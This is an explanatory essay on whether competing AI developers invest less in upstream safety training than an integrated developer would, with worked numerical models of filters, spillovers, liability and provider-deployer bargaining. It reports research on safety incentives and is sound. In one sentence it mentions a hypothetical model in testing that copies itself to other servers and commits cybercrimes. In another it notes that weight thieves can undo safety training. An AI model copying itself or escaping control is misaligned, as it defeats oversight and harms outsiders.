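# Do competing AI developers invest less in prevention than a single integrated developer would?

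## Prevention, remedies and the integrated developer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text of its own. Suppose a user asks about a missed dose and the chatbot recommends doubling the next one, which is toxic for that drug. The company behind the chatbot could have dealt with this before release by removing bad medical pages from the training data or by training the model to refer such questions to a pharmacist. It could also leave the model as it is and add a filter, a second program that checks each answer and blocks those that look like dosing instructions.

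Selecting the data and training the model are upstream prevention, which changes what a model can do, or tends to do, before anyone deploys it. The filter, conversation monitoring and patches to a released product are remedial safeguards, which a company adds around or after the model to catch or correct its failures. A filter leaves the model's tendency in place, so any other firm that uses the same model without the filter gets the dangerous answers as well.

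Some measures are harder to place. A model often passes through two firms: a provider trains a general model, and a deployer adapts it and sells a product that runs on it, such as an app for patients. The deployer may add safety training of its own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this arrangement. The provider trains its model against failures such as unqualified advice, and each deployer can then train it further on private data. That extra training happens after the provider's release but before any patient opens the app, and it alters the model itself, so it counts as upstream prevention by the deployer. (Economists also use "upstream" for the provider's position in the supply chain, which is a separate matter.)

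Retraining after an incident is the other case that is hard to classify. If a hospital reports the double-dose answer and the company retrains the model already in use, the retraining is a remedial safeguard because it corrects a failure that patients were already exposed to. If the company uses the same examples to train its next model before release, that training is upstream prevention for the next model.

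In everyday use, "prevention" covers more than it does here. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to AI harms into halting the harm, correcting it, compensating for it, and acting before it occurs. A filter that blocks the dosing answer on launch day would be prevention in that scheme because no patient comes to harm, but it is still a remedial safeguard in the sense above because the model has not changed.

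### Two senses of integration

An integrated developer is a single firm that bears the combined costs and gains of firms that would otherwise decide separately. How its investment in prevention compares with that of competing developers depends heavily on which firms it combines.

Horizontal integration replaces several rival developers with one. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study this kind of comparison for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people across many kinds of mental work. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, their work began with the question of whether there should be one firm or many. A forum post, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, considers merging the Western projects into one. It predicts less racing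 among those projects but leaves open the effect on racing with China. The merged Western developer would still be a competitor if it had a Chinese rival.

Vertical integration puts one firm in place of a model provider and the firms that build on its model. Hopkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example from health care. One company supplies a speech-to-text model that transcribes doctors' notes, and another supplies a model that uses patient records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it less accurate for certain medical terms spoken in some accents. The sepsis model then misjudges patients' risk, and several hospitals drop it. The transcription company may never learn that its update was the cause, and it loses nothing when the hospitals leave. If one firm owned the whole chain, it would bear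 the cost of both the failure and the fix, and could order staged releases or testing before deployment without negotiating. Hopkins and colleagues add that such a firm would set its priorities by its own business goals, which may not be those of hospitals or patients.

An industry can be integrated in one sense and competitive in the other. The same authors give the example of mid-twentieth-century American carmakers, which each ran their own supply chain and competed with each other for buyers. Studies also use the terms differently. In the health-care case, "horizontal integration" means that one company owns the transcription model, the sepsis model and the other models that a hospital uses together. These models don't compete with each other, so the case provides little evidence about a merger of competing developers.

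### Three outcomes to compare

Studies of competition and safety compare up to three outcomes. The first is the equilibrium that separate firms reach, where no firm could gain by changing only its own choice. The second is the joint-profit benchmark, the choices an integrated developer would make because they maximise the firms' combined profit. The third is the social optimum, the choices that maximise benefits minus harms for everyone, including people outside the market.

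The joint-profit benchmark is not the social optimum, and treating it as one causes much confusion. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares AI laboratories that each choose their own research speed with a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Gan notes that this rule is not a social optimum. It omits consumer surplus, the value that customers get beyond what they pay, and losses that fall outside the laboratories' own stakes. Tsoy's measure, "market welfare", lies between the two. It adds consumers' utility to the firms' profits, but in the main version of the model it leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. The harm to a patient poisoned by the double dose would count only through the deployer's fines or lost reputation.

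Even a developer with no rivals can depart from the social optimum, and Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show when. Their firm decides whether to deploy a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. If the technology is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C. If it is unsafe, the firm pays a liability L while society suffers total harm D, which is at least as large as L. In the simplest version, with one period and no chance to test, the firm deploys when

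(1 − λ) − λL > 0, that is, when λ < 1/(1 + L).

The same sum for society as a whole favours deployment when

(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD > 0, that is, when λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

The two thresholds coincide only if D/L = 1 + C. Suppose consumers' gain C is 1 and the firm's liability L is 3, so the firm deploys whenever the risk is below 25 percent. If total harm D is 18, society's threshold is 10 percent, and the firm deploys at risks between 10 and 25 percent when it shouldn't. If D is 4, society's threshold is 33 percent, and at risks between 25 and 33 percent the firm holds back a product that would do more good than harm on average. The lone developer ignores both the harm beyond its liability and the gain to consumers, and either can be larger.

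So even if rivals do less upstream prevention than an integrated developer would, the integrated developer may not do enough, and if they do just as much, both could fall short of the social optimum and leave patients unsafe. Joint profit is also a poor guide to the public interest because an integrated developer would end price wars as well as races that erode safety. Price wars leave all the sellers worse off but mostly benefit buyers, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

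### Why separate firms depart from the joint-profit benchmark

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the decision-maker. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles in 2018 and endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. In the medical case, a user might give the double dose to an elderly parent who never chose the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes such harm to third parties as a market failure.

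Developers can also impose externalities on each other, and a merger removes only these. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the commercial stakes of all of them. A laboratory that speeds up therefore endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own, but it counts only its own, which is a third of the industry's loss if there are three identical laboratories. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A single owner of all three would count the whole loss to the laboratories, but not the losses to everyone else.

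A spillover is a benefit that other firms get from one developer's safety work without paying for it. If a company publishes a training method that stops models from giving dangerous dosing advice, its competitors can copy it, so the company has less reason to pay for the research. Information can also spill over. Choi and colleagues model two firms whose technologies have related risks, so when one firm deploys, the other learns something about the safety of its own product. Each may then wait for the other to go first. Unlike a race, this pushes the firms to release later than would maximise their joint profit.

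Business stealing is a firm's gain from drawing customers away from a rival. An integrated developer would not count it, because the customers only move from one part of the firm to another. Business stealing can raise safety spending, although the usual worry is that firms will cut safety work to release early and win customers. In Tsoy's model, fewer accidents mean lower costs, and a deployer with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. Part of its gain from safety training is therefore its rivals' loss, and a joint owner of all the deployers would not pay for that part.

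Developers gain most from early release when there is a first-mover advantage, the lasting extra profit or market share that goes to the firm that deploys first. Choi and colleagues model it as the share of the market, above one half, that the first firm keeps after a rival enters. They attribute it partly to the user data that an early product collects and the difficulty customers have in switching. Its strength in AI is uncertain. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better, since they can use the pioneer's research and know more about the market and its regulation. If the advantage is weak, developers have much less reason to hurry.

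How much a firm spends on one measure also depends on the other measures available. Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises the value of the other. A filter that already catches nearly every dangerous dosing answer leaves little for training to prevent, so the filter and training are substitutes. They are complements if training makes the remaining errors easier for the filter to detect.

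Tsoy's deployers treat the provider's training as a substitute for their own. Each has a target level of safety training, k_m, and adds only what is missing:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Here n is the amount of safety data that the provider uses, and the exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that general data suits the deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data. A deployer with a target of 100 that receives the equivalent of 60 from the provider adds 40. Both quantities are training, however, so the formula does not show whether a filter displaces training. The word "complementary" in technical work may also not have its economic meaning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's early training data to improve its later behaviour, and calls it complementary to the training that follows. Economic complements raise each other's value, but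 two methods can be useful together without doing so.

### The two questions and the evidence for them

The first question is how much cheap remedial safeguards weaken a company's incentive to invest in upstream prevention. The second is whether several competing developers invest less in upstream prevention than one integrated developer would. The answer to the second may differ between horizontal and vertical integration.

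Economic theory can show which assumptions make a remedy displace prevention and which make rivals do less than the joint-profit benchmark, but not whether those assumptions hold. Models of AI markets add features such as access fees or a race for leadership, though many measure something other than upstream prevention. Gan holds safety effort fixed and lets laboratories choose their research speed. Choi and colleagues study the timing of release, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a firm's resources between speed and safety. None of the three separates training a model from filtering its output. A finding that rivals move faster is relevant to upstream prevention only if the lost time or money would otherwise have gone into it. Gan also presents the baseline figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any laboratory's risk.

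Experiments can test whether people respond to incentives as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varies the private cost of taking risks, while two participants always compete under the same rules. The experiment can show how that cost affects risky choices, but it cannot measure the effect of competition itself because it has no condition with a single developer.

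Other industries provide long records of how real firms behaved, including when the number of competitors or the rules on liability changed, but it is hard to separate the effects of competition from those of other factors. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive for the firms. Good safety in an industry with many rivals may therefore be the result of regulation.

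Technical measurements can show what a filter or a training method costs, what it catches, and whether having one makes the other more or less useful, but not which measures a company will choose to adopt. The conduct of AI companies shows what they chose under competition, but not what a single developer would have done in their place. Their choices are also hard to interpret because, as Askell and colleagues stress, the people who run and staff these companies care about the effects of their products too, so a costly safety measure need not be a response to the market.

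## When a cheap remedy displaces prevention

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker described two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of the loss, as a burglar alarm does. Self-insurance lowers the size of the loss if it happens, as a sprinkler system does in a fire.

A remedy and prevention are usually substitutes. If the remedy already removes 60 of a loss of 100, preventing the failure saves only 40. This holds for any decision-maker who cares about average losses, as long as neither measure changes how well the other works. Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, find that when people can also save, saving, self-protection and self-insurance partly replace one another, and some are replaced more easily than others.

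A cautious decision-maker may not favour prevention. *The economics of self-protection* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that even the simplest model gives results that are far from obvious. Prevention costs money whether or not the loss happens, so it worsens the worst case, in which the company pays for prevention and still suffers the loss. Self-insurance reduces the damage in that case, so a company that mainly fears ruin may put its money into the remedy instead.

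In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) show how a remedy can completely displace prevention. They imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with 15-foot dikes. The islanders can also store food in dry years for the next flood. Higher dikes reduce how much they must save each dry year to have 100 pounds ready for each flood: 100 pounds without dikes, 20 pounds with six-foot dikes, and 10 pounds with 15-foot dikes.

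Suppose one government office builds the dikes and another fills the store. If the store makes up the whole loss at these rates, the islanders live as well in a flood year as in a dry one. Officials who judge dikes only by how much worse off the islanders are in a flood year will see no reason to build any, because the saving appears in the other office's budget. Ihori and McGuire conclude that without coordination, self-insurance completely displaces self-protection. They add that the problem remains when each addition to the store yields less than the one before.

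An AI company could make the same mistake if one team trained the model and another, with its own budget, ran the filters and handled incidents. The training team would not count the money that better training saved the other team. Merging rival developers would not fix this problem, because it can arise within a single firm.

The terms self-protection and self-insurance do not fit AI safeguards exactly. Upstream prevention lowers the chance that a model fails, so it is self-protection, and a patch that shortens the period of harm is self-insurance. A filter stops some failures before they reach anyone, so strictly speaking it lowers the probability of harm. But for a company that cares about average losses, catching 40 percent of failures is worth as much as shrinking every loss by 40 percent, so the same arithmetic covers both. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and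 colleagues, 2024) instead groups filters with safety training, as measures that change which AI capabilities people can use, and reserves "remedial" for steps that society takes after an initial harm, such as rerunning a manipulated election.

### An illustration with two developers

The example below uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any company. It concerns horizontal integration, comparing two rival developers that have one product each with a single developer that owns both.

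Each developer bears a loss of 1 if its product fails and the failure gets through. Developer i chooses an amount of upstream prevention, p_i, and its product fails with probability 1 − p_i − 0.5p_j, where p_j is the other developer's prevention. Half of each developer's prevention therefore spills over to the other. Developer i also chooses a remedy that catches a share r_i of its failures. Prevention costs 2p_i² and the remedy costs ½kr_i², so a lower k means a cheaper remedy. The expected cost to developer i is

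C_i = (1 − p_i − 0.5p_j)(1 − r_i) + 2p_i² + ½kr_i².

A rival minimises this cost and takes the other's prevention as given. Setting the derivatives with respect to p_i and r_i to zero gives two conditions:

4p_i = 1 − r_i

kr_i = 1 − p_i − 0.5p_j.

The left side of each condition is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the loss that the effort avoids. Displacement comes from the top condition, because prevention is worth less when the remedy catches more failures. The other condition adds a feedback, because the remedy is more useful when the product fails more often.

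An integrated developer minimises C_1 + C_2. It counts what its work on one product does for the other, so its condition for prevention becomes

4p_i = (1 − r_i) + 0.5(1 − r_j).

The condition for the remedy stays the same, since a filter on one product does nothing for the other. Because the two products are identical, the solutions for k of at least 1 are

rivals: p = (k − 1)/(4k − 1.5)

integrated developer: p = 1.5(k − 1)/(4k − 2.25)

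with r = (1 − 1.5p)/k in both cases. The table gives the results per product for an expensive remedy (k = 2) and a cheap one (k = 1.25).

| | Rivals, k = 2 | Integrated, k = 2 | Rivals, k = 1.25 | Integrated, k = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, p | 0.154 | 0.261 | 0.071 | 0.136 |
| Share of failures caught, r | 0.385 | 0.304 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| Probability of failure | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
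| Expected uncaught harm | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Total expected cost | 0.669 | 0.652 | 0.584 | 0.580 |

The cheap remedy cuts prevention by about half for both the integrated developer and the rivals. With it, even the integrated developer does less prevention (0.136) than the rivals do with the expensive remedy (0.154). In this example, the price of the remedy can affect prevention more than the number of developers does.

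A cheaper remedy widens the relative difference between the structures but narrows the absolute one. The integrated developer does 1.7 times as much prevention as a rival when the remedy is expensive and 1.9 times as much when it is cheap, while the absolute gap shrinks from 0.107 to 0.065. Without any remedy the ratio would be 1.5, due to the spillover alone. A remedy raises the ratio because the rivals' products fail more often, so the rivals rely more on the remedy, and this feedback lowers their prevention further. If k falls to 1, the remedy catches everything and prevention stops under both structures.

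Uncaught harm falls when the cheap remedy displaces prevention, from 0.47 to 0.26 for the rivals and from 0.42 to 0.29 for the integrated developer. With the cheap remedy, the integrated developer does almost twice as much prevention as the rivals but lets through slightly more harm, because it spends less on catching failures. Ranking the two by prevention would therefore wrongly make the integrated developer look safer in this case. Its total cost is still lower than the rivals'.

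If the failures that no remedy can catch are a fixed share of all failures, however, a cheaper remedy makes them more common. The probability of failure rises from 0.77 to 0.89 for the rivals and from 0.61 to 0.80 for the integrated developer. Suppose one failure in a hundred also does damage to outsiders that no remedy can stop and the developers never pay for. The cheaper remedy then raises total harm under rivalry if that damage is more than about 177 times an ordinary loss. For the integrated developer, whose failure rate rises more, the threshold is about 72 times. Whether displacement is dangerous therefore depends mostly on these rare failures, and a company can learn little about them from its records of ordinary incidents.

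Theft is one way a model can end up without its remedies. A filter usually runs on the company's own servers, so a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gets the model without the filter. Bernardi and colleagues list leaks and theft among the reasons not to rely on safeguards alone, and they point out that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply undo some safety training. They consider unlearning, which is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, harder to reverse. Upstream prevention therefore helps after a theft only to the extent that it survives such tampering.

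### When customers reward prevention

The rivals in the illustration gain no customers from being safer. Suppose now that customers can see how much prevention each developer does and move towards the developer that does more. Let g be a developer's gain from one more unit of prevention because of customers it takes from its rival. The rival's condition becomes

4p_i = 1 − r_i + g.

The integrated developer gains nothing from business stealing, so its condition does not change. Rivals do more prevention than the integrated developer once g exceeds (1 − r)/2, where r is the integrated developer's remedy. This threshold equals the benefit to the other product that a rival ignores. It is about 0.35 with the expensive remedy and about 0.18 with the cheap one.

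A cheap remedy thus makes it easier for business stealing to reverse the ranking, because the neglected spillover is worth less when most failures are caught anyway. This assumes that g stays the same, but it may not. Customers who notice only the failures that reach them would reward a good filter as readily as good training, and would have less reason to reward training once the filter worked well.

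The strength of this reward depends on whom the product harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the law-and-economics literature on this question. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for a larger role for insurers.) The literature distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's customers from accidents that harm outsiders. A user harmed by following a chatbot's faulty advice is a customer. In one of Trout's examples of harm to outsiders, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes.

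Harm to customers can cost a firm money even if no court makes it pay. A customer who would pay 10 for a product that never fails, but correctly expects an uncaught loss of 0.47, will pay only 9.53. If the developer reduces the expected loss by 0.1, it can charge 0.1 more or win customers from a rival at the old price. In the simplest models of this kind, as Trout reports, the market can partly or fully replace liability, and the number of competitors makes little difference to safety.

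The argument depends on what customers know about the risk. The less they know about a product's safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the efficient level, which in this literature means the social optimum, not the level that maximizes joint profit. When products are similar enough that customers can easily switch, firms may compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is efficient. When products differ a lot, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and may reduce care to increase its profit. A good reputation can substitute for information that customers lack, but Trout cites models in which reputation works less well as competition increases. These problems especially affect upstream prevention because customers cannot easily inspect a developer's training data.

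Outsiders have no such influence, and buyers have little reason to pay extra for outsiders' safety. When accidents harm outsiders, business stealing works only through a developer's costs. Safety work that reduces its liability payments lets it undercut its rivals, much as Tsoy's deployers take sales from theirs by having fewer accidents. Without liability, or customers who care somewhat about outsiders, this gain disappears and g is close to zero.

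The illustration also shows that making the developers pay for the full harm raises prevention far more than merging them does. Suppose the whole loss of 1 falls on outsiders and the developers have to pay only a fifth of it. At k = 2, rivals then choose p = 0.045 and the integrated developer chooses 0.068. If the rivals had to pay the full loss, they would choose 0.154.

Courts cannot always make a firm pay in full for the harm it causes, because it can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof, and a large enough catastrophe would make even a rich company judgment-proof. Trout cites a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners also want the firm to survive so they can collect its future profits. If liability is the main threat to survival, the firm may take more care than is efficient, but if weak sales are the main threat, it takes even less care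 than its limited assets alone would explain. Strong competition could therefore reduce the care firms take to protect outsiders by making bankruptcy from low profits more likely, even though every firm faces the same liability law.

Competition can also reduce prevention by making each firm smaller. Research on safer training is largely a fixed cost, which a developer pays once, before release, however many customers it later serves. Trout reports that more competition leaves each firm with less output to spread this cost over, which lowers its return on the research. The illustration above omits this effect because it gives every product its own prevention cost. Without the spillover and the remedy, a developer with one product minimises (1 − p) + 2p² and chooses p = 0.25, while a developer that can use the same training for two products minimises 2(1 − p) + 2p² and chooses p = 0.5. A merger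 would thus raise prevention even if no safety work spilled over between rivals, provided the merged firm could replace two models with one.

### When a remedy leaves prevention in place

A cheap filter can also lead a developer to invest more in training if training makes the remaining failures easier to catch, for instance by teaching a model to give all dosing advice in one fixed format. But training leaves the filter fewer failures to catch, so the two measures are complements only if training increases the total number of failures the filter catches.

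That condition is hard to meet. If a rival in the illustration raises its own prevention by 0.1 from the starting point at k = 2, its probability of failure falls from 0.77 to 0.67, or by 13 percent. To gain value, the filter would then have to catch a share of failures more than about 15 percent larger than before. A filter that already catches 90 percent of failures cannot improve that much. If training removes more than a tenth of the failures, such a filter loses value even if it becomes perfect. Training and filtering are therefore most likely to be complements where the filter is still poor. Whether AI safeguards meet the condition has to be measured.

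Prevention is also harder to displace with a remedy when the harm is irreversible. A patch can stop further failures and compensation can replace lost money, but neither brings back a patient who has died. Bernardi and colleagues list loss of life among the possible effects of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and compensation schemes and rapid repair plans among the possible responses. Ehrlich and Becker's theory concerned goods that people can value at a market price. In the 1970s, Cook and Graham noted that no similar theory existed for irreplaceable goods, which have no perfect substitute on any market, and set out to provide one.

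In the illustration, suppose that half of all failures do harm that no remedy can reduce, and that the developer pays for all of that harm. The condition for prevention becomes 4p = 1 − 0.5r. With the cheap remedy, rivals now choose p = 0.216, three times as much as before. Switching from the expensive remedy to the cheap one lowers their prevention only from 0.230 to 0.216. The remedy still displaces some prevention, but only because of the half of failures whose harm it can reduce.

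A filter that blocks a dangerous answer acts before the harm, so it can displace prevention even where the harm would be permanent. A patch lets a developer release now and repair later, so it cannot protect the first victims. Permanent harm also gives a developer little reason to invest in prevention if the developer does not expect to pay for the damage. Society has the strongest reason to prevent harm that is both permanent and larger than the developer's assets, but such harm adds little to the developer's own incentive.

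### Shared protection and private insurance

In the illustration, each developer's prevention adds to the other's, but spillovers can take other forms. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004), a paper on the economics of computer security, treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good, one that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. It compares three cases. Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts in the total-effort case, on the smallest effort in the weakest-link case, and on the largest effort in the best-shot case.

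Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) applied these cases to computer security in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* and related work. Users in their games can invest in protection, such as a firewall, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds against anyone on the network. They can also invest in self-insurance, such as a backup, which reduces only their own losses. Protection resembles a published training method, which helps every developer, while self-insurance resembles a filter on one company's product.

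A numerical example shows why the form of the spillover matters. Ten users each lose 100 if an attack succeeds. Full protection costs each user 20, and a backup that removes a user's entire loss costs 50. A single owner of all ten computers represents the integrated developer.

The first case is total effort, in which each of ten users contributes a tenth of the network's security. A user who pays 20 for protection lowers the group's expected loss by 100 but her own by only 10, so she buys the backup instead, as does everyone else. A single owner would protect every computer at 20 each. Protection is missing here because there are so many users, and nobody would pay for it even if there were no backup. With four users, each would save 25 by spending 20, so all four would protect themselves. A partial merger could therefore make a large difference, even if several firms remained.

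In the weakest-link case, the backup does displace protection. If everyone else protects, each user does best to protect too, because 20 is less than 50. But protection is wasted if even one other user neglects it. Let x be the probability that this happens. Protecting then costs a user 20 + 100x on average, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 50 for the backup. She would keep protecting until x reached 80 percent without backups, but only until it reached 30 percent with them. If she thinks each of the nine others has an independent 4 percent chance of failing to protect, x is already 31 percent. A backup that cost 30 would lower the threshold to 10 percent, which x would reach if each of the others had just over a 1 percent chance of failing. A cheap private remedy therefore makes shared protection fragile, and more so as the number of participants grows. A single owner of all ten computers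 doesn't face this uncertainty, because she controls whether each one is protected.

The best-shot case gives the clearest example of waste. Protecting one user is enough to make all ten safe, so a single owner would pay 20 once. Suppose backups now cost only 15. No user will spend 20 on protection when she can make herself safe for 15, so all ten buy backups and spend 150 in total, more than seven times what was necessary.

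A safety training method that one AI developer discovers and publishes is close to the best-shot case, since the others need only copy it. Gan's shared hazard is closer to the weakest-link case, because careful laboratories remain exposed to a careless one. A company's own filter is a poor backup against that hazard because it does nothing about a rival's model. Prevention there would instead be displaced by a remedy that protects what a laboratory has at stake from other laboratories' accidents. The security games also leave out competition for customers, so they omit business stealing, which might raise protection again.

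There is little experimental evidence, and it concerns a related question. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016) ran what they describe as the first experimental test of Ehrlich and Becker's prediction that people treat market insurance and self-insurance as substitutes. Participants replaced one with the other, but less than the theory predicts. Both measures reduce the size of a loss, so the experiment did not test whether a remedy displaces prevention. The result still gives some reason to expect that people respond less to the price of a remedy than the formulas above imply. A direct test would vary the price of private insurance in a game with shared protection, and compare groups whose members decide separately with groups in which one person decides for all.

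## Models of one provider and the firms that build on it

A travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website usually buys the language model from another company. The provider can train the model not to give legal advice about cancelled bookings, and the agency can train it further on its own customers' questions. Each would rather the other did more of the work. This section is about vertical integration, and whether a provider and the firms that build on its model do less upstream prevention when they decide separately than one firm that owned them all would.

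### A market with one provider

In Tsoy's example, one provider serves several travel agencies that compete for customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for access, adds as much safety training of its own as it wants, and finally decides how much to sell. Everyone foresees the later steps, so when the provider trains the model, it knows how the agencies will respond.

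An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

The first term, a, is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model. The second is the cost, such as fines and lost reputation, of accidents that more safety training would avoid, and b sets its size. The agency's own safety data is k and the provider's is n, which includes a baseline of 1 for the safety the model has before any extra training. The exponent ρ again discounts the provider's general data. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units from the provider count as much as 10 units of the agency's own data. The exponent β sets how fast accident costs fall with training. If β is 0.5, halving them takes four times as much training.

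The agency responds to the provider's training by the rule given earlier:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

It tops the model up to its target, k_m. The target is the point at which one more unit of training costs as much as it saves:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of the agency's training, and A is the profit the agency gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit. Extra work by the provider therefore saves the agencies money, but it makes their chatbots safer only if it takes them past the target.

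### What cheaper training by deployers does

The table below shows results from Tsoy's formulas, using values chosen for easy arithmetic. Five agencies sell similar products (γ = 0.8, on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones), and ρ and β are both 0.5. The provider charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power. Its data costs an eighth as much per unit as an agency's, and the agencies' target is 60.

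| | Provider's data, n | Its worth to each agency, n^ρ | Added by each agency, k | Total safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Separate firms, agencies' training at half price | 25 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 400 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

When the agencies' training costs halve, the provider cuts its own safety data to a quarter. As long as the agencies still train, the provider's work is worth only what it saves them in training costs, so it can now charge only half as much for the same contribution. It cuts back until the last unit of data contributes twice as much as before, which with ρ = 0.5 happens at a quarter of the original amount.

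This is the substitution described in the previous section, but between two firms. Total safety does not fall, because the agencies make up the difference. In the example, total safety rises from 60 to 95 because cheaper training also raises the agencies' target, and the cost of avoidable accidents falls by about a fifth. However, the provider's own model is less safe, which affects anyone who uses it without an agency's extra training. Tsoy counts only accidents at the agencies, not among these users.

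A filter would reduce the agencies' prevention rather than the provider's. Tsoy's analysis has no remedial safeguards, but a simple one can be added. Suppose each agency gets a free filter that catches half of the avoidable accidents, so that b halves. The agencies' target falls from 60 to about 38, and the chatbots make about 26 percent more avoidable errors before filtering, but the cost of the errors that get through still falls by 37 percent. The provider invests less when agencies can train cheaply, but the filter does not change its investment, because b has no effect on what its data saves the agencies in training costs.

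### Why the provider does too little

The provider invests little in safety training because it bears the full cost but recovers only part of the benefit through the fee. It pays for the training before it bargains with each agency over the agency's gain from the model, net of accident costs and the agency's own training. In Tsoy's solution, the fee covers the provider's running costs plus a share φ of that gain, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. If φ is 0.5, training that saves an agency 100 raises the fee by only 50.

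With a subscription fee and ρ = 0.5, the provider therefore invests a quarter of the joint optimum, 100 units of data instead of 400. This fraction is also calculated from the formulas and holds only while the agencies still add training of their own. Fees charged by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, make the shortfall worse. They add to the cost of each sale, so the agencies produce less and a given fee reduces their profit more. With per-token fees, the provider in the example would choose about 50 units, an eighth of the joint optimum.

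The agencies would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more. If the provider used 400 units, each agency could reach the same total of 60 by adding 40 units instead of 50, and the provider and agencies together would spend about 5 percent less on safety. But each agency negotiates only its own fee, and the provider's training benefits all five, so they never agree to make that payment. In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but does not make the agencies' chatbots less safe.

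The shortfall can disappear when the provider does all the training and serves enough agencies, since one round of its training then benefits many products. Its fee now depends on what each agency gains from fewer accidents, including sales taken from rivals. With the same five agencies and a subscription fee, the formulas imply about 1.6 times as much provider data as the joint-profit benchmark.

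Moving legal responsibility from the agencies to the provider may also change little. Tsoy considers a regulator that splits the existing liability between them without adding to it. The provider passes its share on through higher fees, and neither investment nor profits change. Adding liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which reduces what the firms gain from safety work.

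### Why competing deployers do more than the benchmark

The joint-profit benchmark has far more training by the provider but much less safety in total. The agencies' target is 60 when they decide separately and about 25 when everyone coordinates. For m agencies, the ratio of the two targets is

[(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β)).

With five agencies, γ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, this is (4.4/1.2)^(2/3), or about 2.4. Business stealing, which the benchmark leaves out, causes the difference. The cost of avoidable accidents per sale is about 54 percent higher under the benchmark.

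The benchmark combines two changes. It unites the provider with the agencies, which is vertical integration, and it stops the agencies from competing through safety investment, though they still choose their sales separately, so it is not a complete merger. If the agencies served separate customers, γ would be close to 0 and the ratio close to 1. Coordination would then shift training to the provider without changing total safety, as long as the agencies still added something. The fall from 60 to 25 therefore comes from less competition between deployers, not from common ownership of provider and deployer.

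More competition can also make each chatbot less safe. With two agencies instead of five, all else equal, the target would be about 81 instead of 60, because each agency would sell more and so gain more from a lower cost per sale. The five agencies invest more than the benchmark for five agencies, but each has a less safe chatbot than either of the two would have.

A target of 60 may not be too high for society either. Tsoy's measure of market welfare is highest at a target of about 54 in this example, but it omits harm to consumers that the agencies don't pay for. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. If training can prevent all of it, the formulas imply that 60 is too low once the unpaid harm exceeds about 22 percent of what the accidents cost the agencies. If the unpaid harm equals that cost, the best target is about 80. However, training may be unable to prevent some accidents. Safer chatbots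 lower the agencies' costs and increase their sales, and more sales lead to more of these accidents, which is an argument for a lower target.

These results apply to ordinary errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic harm and considers accidents whose frequency falls smoothly as safety data increases. The formulas also assume that the AI model has only a small effect on an agency's costs, so that no agency can use it to drive the others out of business. This assumption may not fit an industry that AI is changing quickly.

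The model is also limited by having only one provider. Tsoy argues that more providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, because a second provider only gives the agencies a better alternative when they bargain. This conclusion seems too strong. In the proposed extension, the agencies choose their provider before it invests, so no provider can win customers by being safer. A provider's incentive to invest also grows with the number of agencies it serves. By the same formula, a provider that kept only half of its customers would invest a quarter as much when ρ is 0.5.

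### A safety floor that lowers safety

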